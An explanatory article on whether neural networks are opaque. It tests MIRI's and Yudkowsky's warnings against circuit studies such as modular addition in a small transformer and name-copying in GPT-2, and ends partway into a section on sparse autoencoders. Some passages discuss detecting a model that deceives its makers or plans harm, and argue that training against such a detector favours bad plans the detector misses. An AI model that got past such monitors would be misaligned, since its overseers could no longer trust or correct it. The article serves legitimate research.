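# What interpretability research shows about early warnings that neural networks would stay opaque

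## What was predicted about neural network opacity

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from what goes on inside it. Neural networks are the technology behind chatbots, image generators and most other prominent AI systems of recent years. An automatic training process, rather than a programmer, produces the steps by which a network reaches its answers, so anyone who wants to know those steps has to work them out afterwards.

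From 2013 on, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, warned that trained networks would be hard to inspect. In 2021 MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that attempts to interpret them would achieve too little and come too late. Interpretability research has grown considerably since then, and people now cite its results both as refutations of the warnings and as confirmations. They disagree partly because there were several warnings, and some could be right even if others were wrong.

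### Numbers that can all be read

A neural network consists of simple arithmetic units called neurons. Each neuron takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each of them by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. With inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and a constant b, the output is

max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b).

A layer is a set of neurons that process the same inputs in parallel. Their outputs become the next layer's inputs, and a large model has dozens of layers. A layer's weights form a matrix, a rectangular table of numbers. Language models also contain attention layers, which use information from earlier words to process each word, and these too consist largely of matrix multiplication.

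Training sets a network's weights using an algorithm called gradient descent, which compares the network's output with the desired output on a batch of examples, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The weights don't change after training. Activations are the numbers the network computes while it processes a particular input, so they change with every prompt. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, point out in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that interpretability researchers mostly study activations. Activations are evidence about what a system is thinking, but explaining why it thinks that means understanding the weights, which is harder.

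Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes neural networks as "grown more than they are built". Developers set the conditions for growth but cannot foresee the exact structure that emerges. When they look inside, they find "vast matrices of billions of numbers". In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, similarly compares developers to a gardener who can plant a tomato seed, water it and weed around it, and still have no idea how the plant works.

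Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, from a company that sells interpretability tools, stresses that researchers can inspect every weight and activation in a neural network. Neuroscientists have nothing close to that access to a brain. But full access does not guarantee understanding. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, wrote in MIRI's August 2013 post *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* that if engineers could copy a whole human brain into a computer today, the copy would still be mostly a black box, even though anyone could look up every bit of it with ordinary database tools. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the difficulty to the level of description. Someone who asks how a car's differential lets two wheels turn at different speeds wants to hear about gears. A description of the quantum fields in the metal could be correct without answering the question. A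 list of weights is also complete and accurate but at the wrong level. Opacity here means that people can read all of a system's weights and activations but cannot tell from them why it behaves as it does.

A network represents features, which are properties of the input or of the model's computation. A feature usually corresponds to a direction in the activations, meaning a particular mixture of many neurons. A layer can hold more of these directions than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition. Because a neuron often doesn't stand for a single feature, noting what each neuron responds to doesn't work well as a way to describe the network at a better level.

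A toy case shows the trick. Take two neurons, let their values go negative for simplicity, and suppose the network must keep track of three features: French text, legal terms and dates. It can give each feature a direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

- French text: (1, 0)
- legal terms: (−½, √3/2)
- dates: (−½, −√3/2)

When the input is French and contains no legal term or date, the two activations are 1 and 0. To measure how strongly a feature is present, we multiply each activation by the matching entry in the feature's direction and add the products. This gives 1 for French and −½ for each of the other two features. If negative results count as zero, these measurements are exactly right, so two neurons can represent three features. The measurements are wrong when a legal term and a date appear together. The activations are then −1 and 0, and the procedure gives half the true strength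 for each. The scheme works well as long as features seldom occur together, which is true of most things a text can be about, and thousands of neurons have room for a very large number of nearly independent directions.

Someone who watches only the neuron that carries the first number will see it respond to French, legal terms and dates, and no single description will fit it. The neuron's activity is not hidden, but the observer has divided the activations in the wrong way and must find the right division before asking about the model's reasons. Work that continues from there to recover the computation itself is called mechanistic interpretability.

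### The warnings, 2013 to 2022

According to what Muehlhauser's post calls a "common view" of AI and reliability, testing a system from the outside gives some confidence in it, and being able to inspect it allows further checks, but "many of AI's most useful methods are among its least transparent". He took this view mainly from engineers who work on safety-critical systems. Rodvold had written in 1999 that a neural network's weights yield "little explicit information" about why it produces a given result. Kurd had written in 2005 that a network's behaviour is spread across weights and links that mean little to an observer. Programs whose knowledge people write out by hand as logical statements, each with a precise meaning, were among the most transparent.

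He also quoted *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a book chapter by Yudkowsky and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom that appeared in print in 2014. The chapter describes a hypothetical bank that uses a learning algorithm to vet mortgage applications. The algorithm never sees an applicant's race, yet it approves fewer and fewer black applicants, and a test with equally qualified people confirms the pattern. If the algorithm is a complicated neural network, it "may prove nearly impossible to understand why, or even how" it does this. If it instead uses decision trees (branching lists of yes-or-no tests) or Bayesian networks (diagrams of probabilities linking named variables), an auditor may be able to discover that it relies on applicants' addresses in poor neighbourhoods. The prediction is hedged with "may", and it concerns the fairly modest task of finding out why an algorithm rejects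 certain applicants.

Muehlhauser left open how transparent neural networks could become. He cited methods for extracting readable rules from them, which he called primitive but improvable, and described in a footnote how researchers learn what a neuron responds to by searching for the inputs that activate it most. He noted that 200 logical rules may be clearer than a Bayesian network of 200 nodes, but asked whether that would still be true with 100,000 of each. He also asked whether the usual categories predict transparency, and how much of it depends on the system and how much on the interface people use to inspect it. He advised investing both in transparent methods and in techniques for making opaque ones clearer. MIRI put its research effort into other approaches to AI, partly for this reason. When he announced the post on the forum LessWrong, under the same title, *Transparency in safety-critical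 systems*, Muehlhauser described the common view as "not universal by any means" and invited readers to say which parts were wrong.

Eight years later, in September 2021, Yudkowsky held an online chat with a group of mostly anonymous guests, and MIRI published the transcript that November. Asked how he felt about the AI safety community, he answered "Very grim" and went through the few researchers he thought worth naming. He predicted that one of them, Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and a pioneer of mechanistic interpretability, would get "far too little done far too late". Yudkowsky expected that by the time the world faced an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with abilities at least as broad as a person's) that nobody could control, the field would be able to offer an "interesting visualized pattern in the attention of the key-value matrices in layer 47", which is a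 diagram of which words a model draws on. People would need to know "okay but was the AGI plotting to kill us or not". He added that Olah was at least doing work "on a pathway to anything important at all", which he thought exceptional.

In the same chat he complained of "giant inscrutable vectors" of numbers. The version people remember came the following June in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons why advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. There, Yudkowsky (2022) wrote that "we've got no idea what's actually going on inside the giant inscrutable matrices". He then repeated the layer-47 point, remarking that graphs of attention do not help answer the question "So was it planning how to kill us or not?"

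### Five claims

**The default claim** is that inspecting a trained network's weights does not explain its behaviour. Everyone quoted above accepts it. The engineers and the 2013 post qualify it with "typically" and "in general", while Yudkowsky states it without qualification. Amodei, who is optimistic about interpretability, also accepts it. New evidence for the default claim therefore does little to show which camp is right, though writers in both camps keep producing it.

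**The permanence claim**, that no feasible amount of research will make such networks understandable, is much stronger. MIRI's critics most like to refute this claim, but it is hard to find anyone at MIRI who made it. The closest thing in Muehlhauser's post is a 1996 quotation from Whitby, who held that with neural networks we will "not in the typical case ever be able to know exactly how" they work. Whitby's only connection to MIRI's argument is being quoted in it, and his words "typical" and "exactly" allow for exceptions and partial understanding. Bostrom and Yudkowsky do write of a loan applicant whom every bank rejects when "nobody can find out even in principle" why, but they present this as a harm that transparent algorithms ought to prevent, and they ask researchers to develop such algorithms. A commenter on Muehlhauser's LessWrong announcement went further than Muehlhauser, and supposed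 that even the best conceivable tool for training neural networks would produce a black box unless it also supplied a formal model of the network's behaviour.

Yudkowsky explicitly does not claim that this opacity is permanent. The preface to *AGI Ruin* states that "none of this is about anything being impossible in principle", and it allows that human science could overcome every difficulty on the list given a hundred years and unlimited retries. MIRI's later edition keeps that passage. One item on the list is more pessimistic. In it, Yudkowsky thinks it "very likely" that the contents of a model like GPT-3 (a language model from 2020) are too alien to translate well into human thoughts, even if people could see past the numbers. If that were true of everything important in a network, a century might not be enough. Given the preface, though, the item is a guess about how hard the job is.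 More recently, outright scepticism about mechanistic interpretability has come from outside MIRI, as in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025).

**The timing claim** is that understanding will lag too far behind capability to be ready when people need it. This is the claim Yudkowsky cares about and holds with the most confidence. He told the chat it was "very, very clear" that, at present rates of progress, if the field meets the AGI that arrives after N years with the alignment ability it gains over those years, everybody dies. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their makers intend.) He was talking about alignment research in general, and his remark about Olah applies the point to interpretability. Muehlhauser's post sets no deadline, so it makes no comparable claim.

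A guest in the chat objected that people solve big problems by solving many small ones. Yudkowsky replied that he probably valued small problems no less than the guest did, but he suspected that the guest expected more time before AGI and a smaller total difficulty. That diagnosis seems right, and it means that no interpretability result alone can settle the timing claim, which is partly a forecast about capabilities. Yudkowsky and Soares, who support spending far more on interpretability, later estimated how much work remains in the field. They guess that it is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to where it would need to be, and since each generation of models is much more complex than the last, they find it hard to see interpretability ever catching up "at the current pace". Their guess spans a factor of a hundred, which suggests how little anyone can measure here.

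**The usefulness claim** is that what researchers understand will not answer the safety question, such as whether a model is deceiving its makers. Yudkowsky asserts this without hedging, most plainly in the layer-47 forecast, where researchers learn something true about the network but nothing about its intent. *AGI Ruin* adds two arguments that would hold even if researchers could answer the question. First, if they found that a moderately strong system was planning to kill people, they could decline to run it, but they still wouldn't know how to build a stronger system without such plans, and a less careful company might go ahead in the meantime. Second, if they used their detector as a training signal and penalised every bad plan it picked up, training would favour bad plans that the detector misses as well as good plans, so the detector would become less reliable the more they trained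 against it. Reading a model's intentions correctly would not be enough to refute either argument, because both concern what people could do with that finding.

**The comparison claim** is that other ways of building capable AI would have been more transparent. Bostrom and Yudkowsky state it with some confidence, calling decision trees and Bayesian networks "much more transparent" to inspection. Muehlhauser is more careful, conceding in a footnote to his post that a Bayesian network with hundreds of nodes that match no human concept may be no clearer than a large neural network. He raises the same worry more generally when he asks about 100,000 rules. He also notes that formal proofs of correctness, the great advantage of logical methods, had so far covered mostly modest programs or parts of programs. In one much-cited success, engineers had applied formal techniques to about a tenth of the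 system.

By 2021 Yudkowsky had grown doubtful that a more legible kind of AI would be enough. In the chat, AI researcher Steve Omohundro proposed controlling AI systems through mathematical proofs about their behaviour, using representations better suited to proof than today's networks. Yudkowsky agreed that such representations would be preferable. But he said that if a machine infers them automatically from data, they will be "uncommented" and poorly matched to human concepts, and a theorem about them will still fall short of guaranteeing that nobody gets hurt. He thereby conceded much of the case against the comparison claim, which later writers have both defended and attacked. It remains the least tested of the five claims because nobody has built the rival system.

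### What would count for and against each

| Claim | A result that would count against it | A result that would count for it |
|---|---|---|
| Default | People explain the behaviour of ordinarily trained networks by reading the weights, with no special methods | Explaining even one simple behaviour takes skilled researchers months, or new instruments |
| Permanence | The share of a network's behaviour that researchers can explain keeps rising, on larger and larger models, at a cost they can afford | A proof that no short explanation exists for networks of this kind, or a long stall in which more effort buys no more understanding |
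| Timing | Researchers can explain the safety-relevant behaviour of the strongest models by the time companies release them | The gap between the newest models and the models that researchers can explain widens from year to year |
| Usefulness | Investigators establish from a model's internals whether it is deceiving people, independent facts bear them out, and watching its behaviour would not have sufficed | Researchers have a detailed account of a model's internals and still miss a deception that was there to find |
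| Comparison | A system of equal ability made of rules, trees or Bayesian networks proves just as hard to follow | Auditors can follow the workings of such a system at full scale |

Several of these results are easy to apply to the wrong claim. If a team reverse-engineers a small network after a year of work, that is some evidence against the permanence claim, but not against the default claim, which is about what people see when they inspect a network. The fact that the work took a year is even slight evidence for the default claim.

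People also mean very different things by "understand". Yudkowsky and Soares use Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, as their standard. They write that its engineers could have explained the full meaning of any number in it, ruled out any other meaning, and predicted with some confidence what changing the number would do. They think interpretability has reached less than a thousandth of that understanding, though they admit they did not calculate the figure. The auditor in the mortgage example needs to learn far less, only that the algorithm relies on addresses. The same research could easily meet the auditor's standard but not the Deep Blue one, in which case one side will report that researchers understand the network and the other that they barely do.

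The timing claim is hard to test because its deadline is the arrival of dangerous AI. Outright confirmation would come too late to be of use, and until then there are only trends to go by. Yudkowsky did once set a date. On the prediction site Manifold he asked, *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful internal pattern* in a large language model whose meaning would have been unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006? He had in mind a well-known paper in which researchers claimed to have found where a model called GPT-J stored the location of the Eiffel Tower, and to have edited that spot so that the model placed the tower in Rome. This would not count, because AI programmers of earlier decades could write down such a fact too. Finding a map with spatial coordinates, or a standard statistical method such as linear regression, somewhere in a model's layers would not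 count either. A yes would require transparency into some part of how models do things that no AI of 2006 could do, such as talking like a person or inventing a funny new joke. In May 2026 the market gave this a 26 percent chance.

Yudkowsky's question is a useful test because it has a date and specifies in advance which successes he would dismiss. It is also an odd test, because he is both the forecaster and the judge, and because it asks whether researchers have found something new rather than whether they have understood the model. If language models turned out to hold a conversation by combining thousands of methods, each described in a textbook from 2006, researchers could explain the whole performance and the answer, on a strict reading of the question, might still be no.

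## Circuits in small networks and for single behaviours

One way to test the claim that neural networks would stay opaque is to choose one thing a trained network does, find the parts responsible, and explain how they do it. Researchers call these parts and the connections between them a circuit. Depending on the study, the parts may be individual neurons, directions in the activations, or larger components. The best-understood circuits come from very small networks or perform one narrow task inside a bigger one. They are the strongest evidence so far that people can follow a computation nobody designed.

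### Curve detectors in an image model

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, then at OpenAI, spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons, and the weights between them, in InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. *Zoom In* (2020) describes neurons in an early layer that respond to curved lines with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each responds most strongly to curves facing one way, and together they cover every orientation. The network learned these curve detectors even though training rewarded it only for naming the right category.

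Many researchers doubted at the time that neurons track features as tidy as curves, and the team tested the idea in several ways. They generated images to activate a neuron as strongly as possible, and the images showed curves. As they rotated photographs, one neuron in the family stopped responding and the next started. For *Curve Detectors*, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each one activated the neuron, and his labels separated cleanly by activation. However, clear and imperfect curves account for only 55 percent of the neuron's total response across the dataset. The team attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. Barely visible changes to a drawn curve also shift the response by several standard deviations.

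The weights are consistent with this. A curve detector gets much of its input from simpler curve detectors in the layer before. The weights from each simpler detector to the full one form a 5-by-5 grid, with one weight for each nearby position in the image. When the two neurons prefer the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid trace a curve, so the full detector is adding up evidence for short pieces of curve along an arc. Simpler detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights and lower the total. Someone who already knows what the neurons respond to can work out this method from the weights.

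If that reading is right, researchers should be able to build curve detectors from the description alone. Olah's slides for a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, report that the team did this with a small Python program, which filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers without copying any from the trained network. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared the hand-made detectors with the natural ones on drawn curves and found that they responded in approximately the same way across a range of radii and orientations. This is a demanding test, because a description that only sounded plausible would be unlikely to produce a working copy. However, the copy is approximate, and the natural detectors also have many smaller weights whose role the team did not understand.

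Most of InceptionV1 remained unexplained. Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of its roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", with much better coverage in the early layers, and he said that nobody yet understood any non-trivial neural network. Superposition caused much of the difficulty. One neuron, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five unrelated meanings feeds into another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, so nobody can interpret it on its own. Olah and colleagues also found a layer with a clean car detector, which looks for windows above wheels, and saw that the next layer spreads the car feature across neurons that mostly respond to dogs.

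This work is consistent with the default claim, because the weights made sense only after the team had spent thousands of hours working out what the neurons meant.

### Addition on a clock face

Researchers can explain a smaller network much more completely. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on addition modulo 113. This means adding two numbers between 0 and 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more. The network had one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons, and trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it memorised those answers and failed on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the other pairs climbed to nearly 100 percent, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. By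 then it must have learned a general method, and the team set out to find it.

The method resembles arithmetic on a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Picture a dial with 113 marks, and let each number be a position of the hand. Adding two numbers means adding two angles, and a hand that passes the top of the dial has subtracted 113 automatically. The network uses five dials, which differ in how far the hand turns for each step of one. On the first it moves 14 marks, and on the others 35, 41, 42 and 52. These are the network's key frequencies. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113, the angle through which the hand turns when the number goes up by one. The computation then has four steps:

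1. The network's input table converts the numbers a and b into the sines and cosines of the angles wa and wb.
2. The attention heads and neurons multiply and combine these to get the sine and cosine of the summed angle. For the cosine, the rule is cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. For every possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a + b − c)). This equals 1, its maximum, when c is the correct answer.
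4. The network adds up the results for the five frequencies and gives the answer with the highest total.

For example, 100 + 50 is 150, which becomes 37 after subtracting 113. Each mark on the dial is 360/113 degrees, or about 3.19. At frequency 14, the number 100 moves the hand 1,400 marks, which is twelve full turns and 44 marks, so it ends up at 140.2 degrees. The number 50 moves it 700 marks, or six full turns and 22 marks, to 70.1 degrees. The two angles add up to 210.3 degrees. The network computes the cosine of that sum using the rule in step 2, as (−0.77 × 0.34) − (0.64 × 0.94), which is −0.86. The number 37 moves the hand 518 marks, or four full turns and 66 marks, also to 210.3 degrees. The difference between the angles is therefore zero, and its cosine is 1, so 37 gets the top score.

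One dial would give a very narrow win. At frequency 14 the number 45 lands just one mark away from 37 and scores 0.998. Adding the other dials separates them:

| Frequency | Score for 37 | Score for 45 | Score for 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.42 | −0.65 |
| Total | 5.0 | 1.4 | 2.6 |

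With equal weight on each dial, no wrong answer beats the 2.6 that 53 gets. (The real network gives some frequencies more weight than others.)

The team tested whether the network depends on the pattern they had found, mainly by ablation, which means deleting part of a network's computation, or overwriting it with an uninformative value, and measuring the change in performance. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output made the network's error much larger. Deleting everything except the five reduced the error by 70 percent, so the parts of the output that the explanation leaves out were slightly harming performance. Removing the ten directions in the neurons' activations that carry the five sines and five cosines made the network do worse than random guessing.

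Nanda and colleagues also replaced parts of the network with their formulas. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a simple expression in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. When the team replaced all 433 with those expressions, the error rose by 3 percent and accuracy did not change. They did not replace the other 79 neurons, which fit less well.

Once they knew the method, the researchers could trace how the network had learned it. They went through saved stages of training and measured how well the network would do using only the five frequencies. The clock method began to form after about 1,400 passes and was in place by about 9,400, while performance on unseen sums was still poor. Performance improved suddenly afterwards, as training removed the memorised answers. In this case, a new ability was detectable in the internals well before it appeared in the behaviour, which is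 the kind of detection that people worried about hidden capabilities want. But the team knew which frequencies to track only because they had already dissected the finished network, and they could not predict when the sudden improvement would come.

Other networks can solve the same problem differently. Zhong and colleagues found in 2023 that models without attention can learn an algorithm that doesn't rely on these trigonometric identities. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) cites this result when it limits its own analysis to models with attention. But *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trained a diffusion model, the kind of network that generates images, to do modular addition on pictures, and again found periodic features combined by trigonometric identities.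 An explanation of one network is therefore a good first guess about the next, but researchers still have to check it. Olah and colleagues had hoped that similar features and circuits would turn up across many models, which would reduce the work interpretability has to do. They wrote that if most features and circuits did not recur, researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year".

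### Finding the right name in GPT-2 small

Language models are trained for more than addition, and their behaviours do not come with a formula for the correct output. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for a circuit in GPT-2 small, a language model with 117 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the indirect object, "Mary". It assigns a higher probability to the correct name than to the other one 99.3 percent of the time.

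The team concentrated on attention heads, the separate units that make up each attention layer. GPT-2 small has 144 of them. Each head assigns a weight to every earlier word and passes on information mainly from the words with the highest weights. Wang and colleagues started from the model's output and worked backwards, replacing a head's output with its output on a similar sentence that used other names and noting which replacements damaged the prediction. This led them to 26 heads, which carry out three main steps:

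1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads detect that the name has occurred before and record where.
2. At the end of the sentence, S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) pick up this record and reduce the attention that later heads give to both Johns.
3. Name-mover heads copy the name that still gets attention, which is Mary, into the prediction.

The S-inhibition heads transmit both the repeated name and its position, and the position matters more. The remaining heads are harder to explain. Some detect the repetition in a second way. Two make the correct answer less likely, and the team speculated that they keep the model from being overconfident when it is wrong.

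To test whether the 26 heads were enough, Wang and colleagues ablated all the others by replacing each one's output with its average over sentences of the same form that contained three unrelated names. This removes the information about who did what but keeps the grammar. They then measured faithfulness, meaning how closely the circuit alone matches the whole model's performance. They measured performance by the average lead of "Mary" over "John" in the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. The whole model's average lead is 3.56, and the circuit's came within 0.46 of that, so the team reported that the circuit achieves 87 percent of the model's performance. This is a share of the average lead and does not mean that the circuit explains 87 percent of the sentences or of the network.

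A faithful circuit can still leave out a lot. When the team knocked out all the name-mover heads, the lead fell by only 5 percent, because eight other heads that normally play little part took over the copying. Anyone who judged the name movers by removing them would have concluded that they hardly mattered. The team therefore added a harder test, completeness. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and checked whether the two still behaved alike. The circuit passed when they removed heads at random or one class at a time. But when they searched for the most damaging combinations, they found sets of heads whose removal made the two differ by as much as 3.09, nearly the size of the original lead. A cruder circuit without the backup heads was about as faithful as the full one, so a good faithfulness score does not show that an explanation is complete.

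The circuit did lead to a correct prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, repeating the other name too should cause errors. When the team inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John's gift, the model preferred "John" 23 percent of the time, up from under 1 percent. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found this trick without knowing the circuit.

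They left the model's neuron layers out of the analysis. Removing any one of these layers, apart from the first, did little harm, but removing all the later ones together made the task impossible, so an essential part of the computation remains unexplained. They also could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do. A first look at the next larger model, GPT-2 medium, showed heads that affect the answer without attending to either name. In 2026, researchers were still trying out new methods on the same task and small model, as *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) did, in part because they could compare the results with an existing circuit.

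### Multiple choice in a 70-billion-parameter model

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tried the same approach on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model with about 600 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. They studied how it answers multiple-choice exam questions with options labelled A to D. To do this, the model must know which answer is right and work out which letter belongs to it. The 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla has some of the knowledge but chooses letters no better than chance, while the 70-billion version gets 68 percent right. The team studied only how the model finds the letter, on six subjects it was particularly good at, and left how it knows the answers for later work.

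The existing methods worked at this scale. Chinchilla has more than 5,000 attention heads, 64 in each of its 80 layers, and the team narrowed the final stage of the task down to 45 components (32 heads and 13 neuron layers). They then used activation patching, in which a component's activations are recorded on one prompt and inserted while the model processes another. When they patched all 45 components with activations from a question that had a different correct letter, they recovered almost all of the model's performance on that other question. A few of the heads are "correct letter" heads, which attend to the letter of the right answer and copy it to the output. An earlier head supplies them with information about which answer is right.

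The team found it harder to explain how these heads recognise the right letter. On ordinary questions, they could compress the signals involved to three dimensions without loss of performance, and those dimensions seemed to represent something like "the Nth item in a list". If so, a head looking for the third item should find it whatever its label. When the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, this account explained only part of the heads' behaviour. The team also had no satisfying explanation for why the two components with the largest direct effect on the answer had a much smaller effect overall.

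So Lieberum and colleagues found the right components but only partly worked out what their signals mean. The meaning matters more for safety. An investigator who knows which heads to watch can follow a familiar behaviour on familiar prompts, but must also know what the heads respond to in order to predict what the model will do on unfamiliar prompts, where the account failed.

### Networks trained to be legible

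All of these teams tried to interpret networks that had already been trained. In November 2025, OpenAI announced an attempt to train networks that are easier to interpret from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues forced most of a model's weights to be zero. Each neuron in an ordinary transformer connects to thousands of others. A neuron with only a few connections is much less able to mix unrelated features, and researchers have fewer paths to trace.

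The method is a small change to ordinary training. After each update, the program keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. It keeps all the weights at first, then gradually fewer, until only about one in a thousand is left in the sparsest models. The team trained these models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a program. For every task, a second program searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task with everything else frozen at its average value.

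One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. The circuit that does this has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) goes through it step by step:

1. In the first layer, one neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark. A second neuron has a positive output for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark.
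2. Several layers later, at the point where the text should end, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, ignoring the words in between.
3. The head copies the second neuron's signal from there to the current position.
4. A positive signal makes the double mark more likely, and a negative signal makes the single mark more likely.

This is the whole algorithm, down to individual weights. The circuit does the task almost perfectly when everything else is frozen, and deleting only the circuit makes the model fail.

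Gao and colleagues had more trouble with a task in which the model must close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is inside another list. The model keeps track of depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. They predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model lose track of the outer bracket, and the full model did fail as the list got longer. This is better evidence than the duplicated-name trick in GPT-2, because few people would think to test for this failure without having seen the mechanism.

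Even in these toy tasks, circuits quickly become harder to understand. The team described three, all chosen because they looked simple. The components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The team is optimistic that someone could have found this circuit just by following connections. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and parts that the team left out of its description have another 1,217. The team only partly explained the third circuit, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a piece of text.

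On average, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in ordinary models that were equally good at predicting code. When the researchers set more weights to zero but kept a model's total size fixed, its circuits got smaller but it performed worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights had smaller circuits and performed better, so the trade-off can improve with scale. But beyond a few tens of millions of nonzero weights, the researchers had difficulty keeping the models interpretable. Sparse models also need between 100 and 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability, and the researchers do not expect anyone to build a leading model this way.

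They hope the sparse models can help explain ordinary ones. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary model, with translators between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became far more likely to produce the other mark. A second, similar experiment had a weaker effect. They would also like to build an interpretable model as capable as GPT-3 and look in it for patterns that recur in larger systems.

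The sparse models also have some bearing on the comparison claim, because they show that the way people build an AI system can make it much easier to follow, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky supposed, even if it is still a neural network trained by gradient descent. Sparse models need more computing power, which may explain why developers who want capable systems have not used this approach.

### The permanence claim after these results

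The permanence claim, in its general form, covers every trained neural network, so a single counterexample, such as the modular-addition network, refutes it. Gradient descent produced this network in the ordinary way, and nobody programmed it to use angles. Nanda and colleagues still wrote down its method in a few lines of school trigonometry, and they replaced most of its neurons with their own formulas without losing accuracy. The hand-built curve detectors are similar evidence for part of a much larger network. Large models are therefore not hard to understand simply because training, rather than a programmer, set their weights.

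These results don't rule out a narrower claim, that large networks doing complicated things will stay opaque. Every team here chose behaviours that were likely to have a short explanation. Wang and colleagues say they picked their task partly because a simple algorithm solves it, and Lieberum and colleagues set aside the part of the exam that requires knowledge. Mathematicians already knew how to describe a compact solution to addition modulo 113. No one knows of a compact method for writing a tactful letter, and a network that writes one may have no short description. Gao and colleagues themselves write that more capable models may do complex tasks "in ways that fundamentally defy simple description".

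Testing the timing claim requires comparing two speeds, and these studies don't allow that comparison. They use different networks, tasks and standards of success, so together they can't show how fast understanding is growing. Gao's team needed roughly a day of a researcher's work to interpret each circuit, which is encouraging. But a program had already isolated the circuit, and the models were designed to be interpretable and were far weaker than the ones companies were selling. No one knows how many circuits a leading model contains, so we can't estimate how long it would take to explain them all.

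These methods are also hard to apply in practice to the question Yudkowsky cares about. Each investigation of a language model began with a behaviour the researchers could name in advance and prompts for which they knew the right answer. Someone looking for a plan that a model conceals has neither, and would first need a way to find out what the model represents without knowing what to look for.

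## Sparse autoencoders and how much of a model they describe

In 2023 researchers began to build inventories of what language models represent, using sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a second, simpler network that learns a large dictionary of directions from a model's activations, then rewrites any set of activations as a sum of a few entries. Researchers don't choose the entries in advance, so the dictionary can contain features they hadn't thought of, but it can also lack features that matter.

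### How the method works

Because of superposition, an SAE must recover more feature strengths than it has activations to work from. This is normally impossible because there are more unknowns than equations, but it becomes possible if most of the strengths are zero. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) explains that researchers can expect most strengths to be zero because superposition only helps a network if its features are rarely active.

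The procedure has four steps:

1. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text and record its activations at one place in the network. This gives one list of numbers, x, for every token (a word or piece of a word).
2. The SAE's first layer, the encoder, computes a strength for each feature in the dictionary. For feature i, the strength is fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + bᵢ). The dot means multiplying each activation by the matching encoder weight and adding the products, and bᵢ is a constant.
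3. The second layer, the decoder, rebuilds the activations from the dictionary. If dᵢ is the direction of feature i and c is a list of constants, the reconstruction is x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … , with one term for every feature.
4. Gradient descent adjusts all of these weights and constants to make the following quantity small, on average over the recorded activations: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + …).

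The double bars denote the length of a list of numbers, treated as an arrow. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the strengths of the active features and is weighted by λ. Without the penalty, an SAE with more features than neurons could copy the activations perfectly using meaningless directions. The penalty includes the length of each direction because training could otherwise lower it without making the features sparser, by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.
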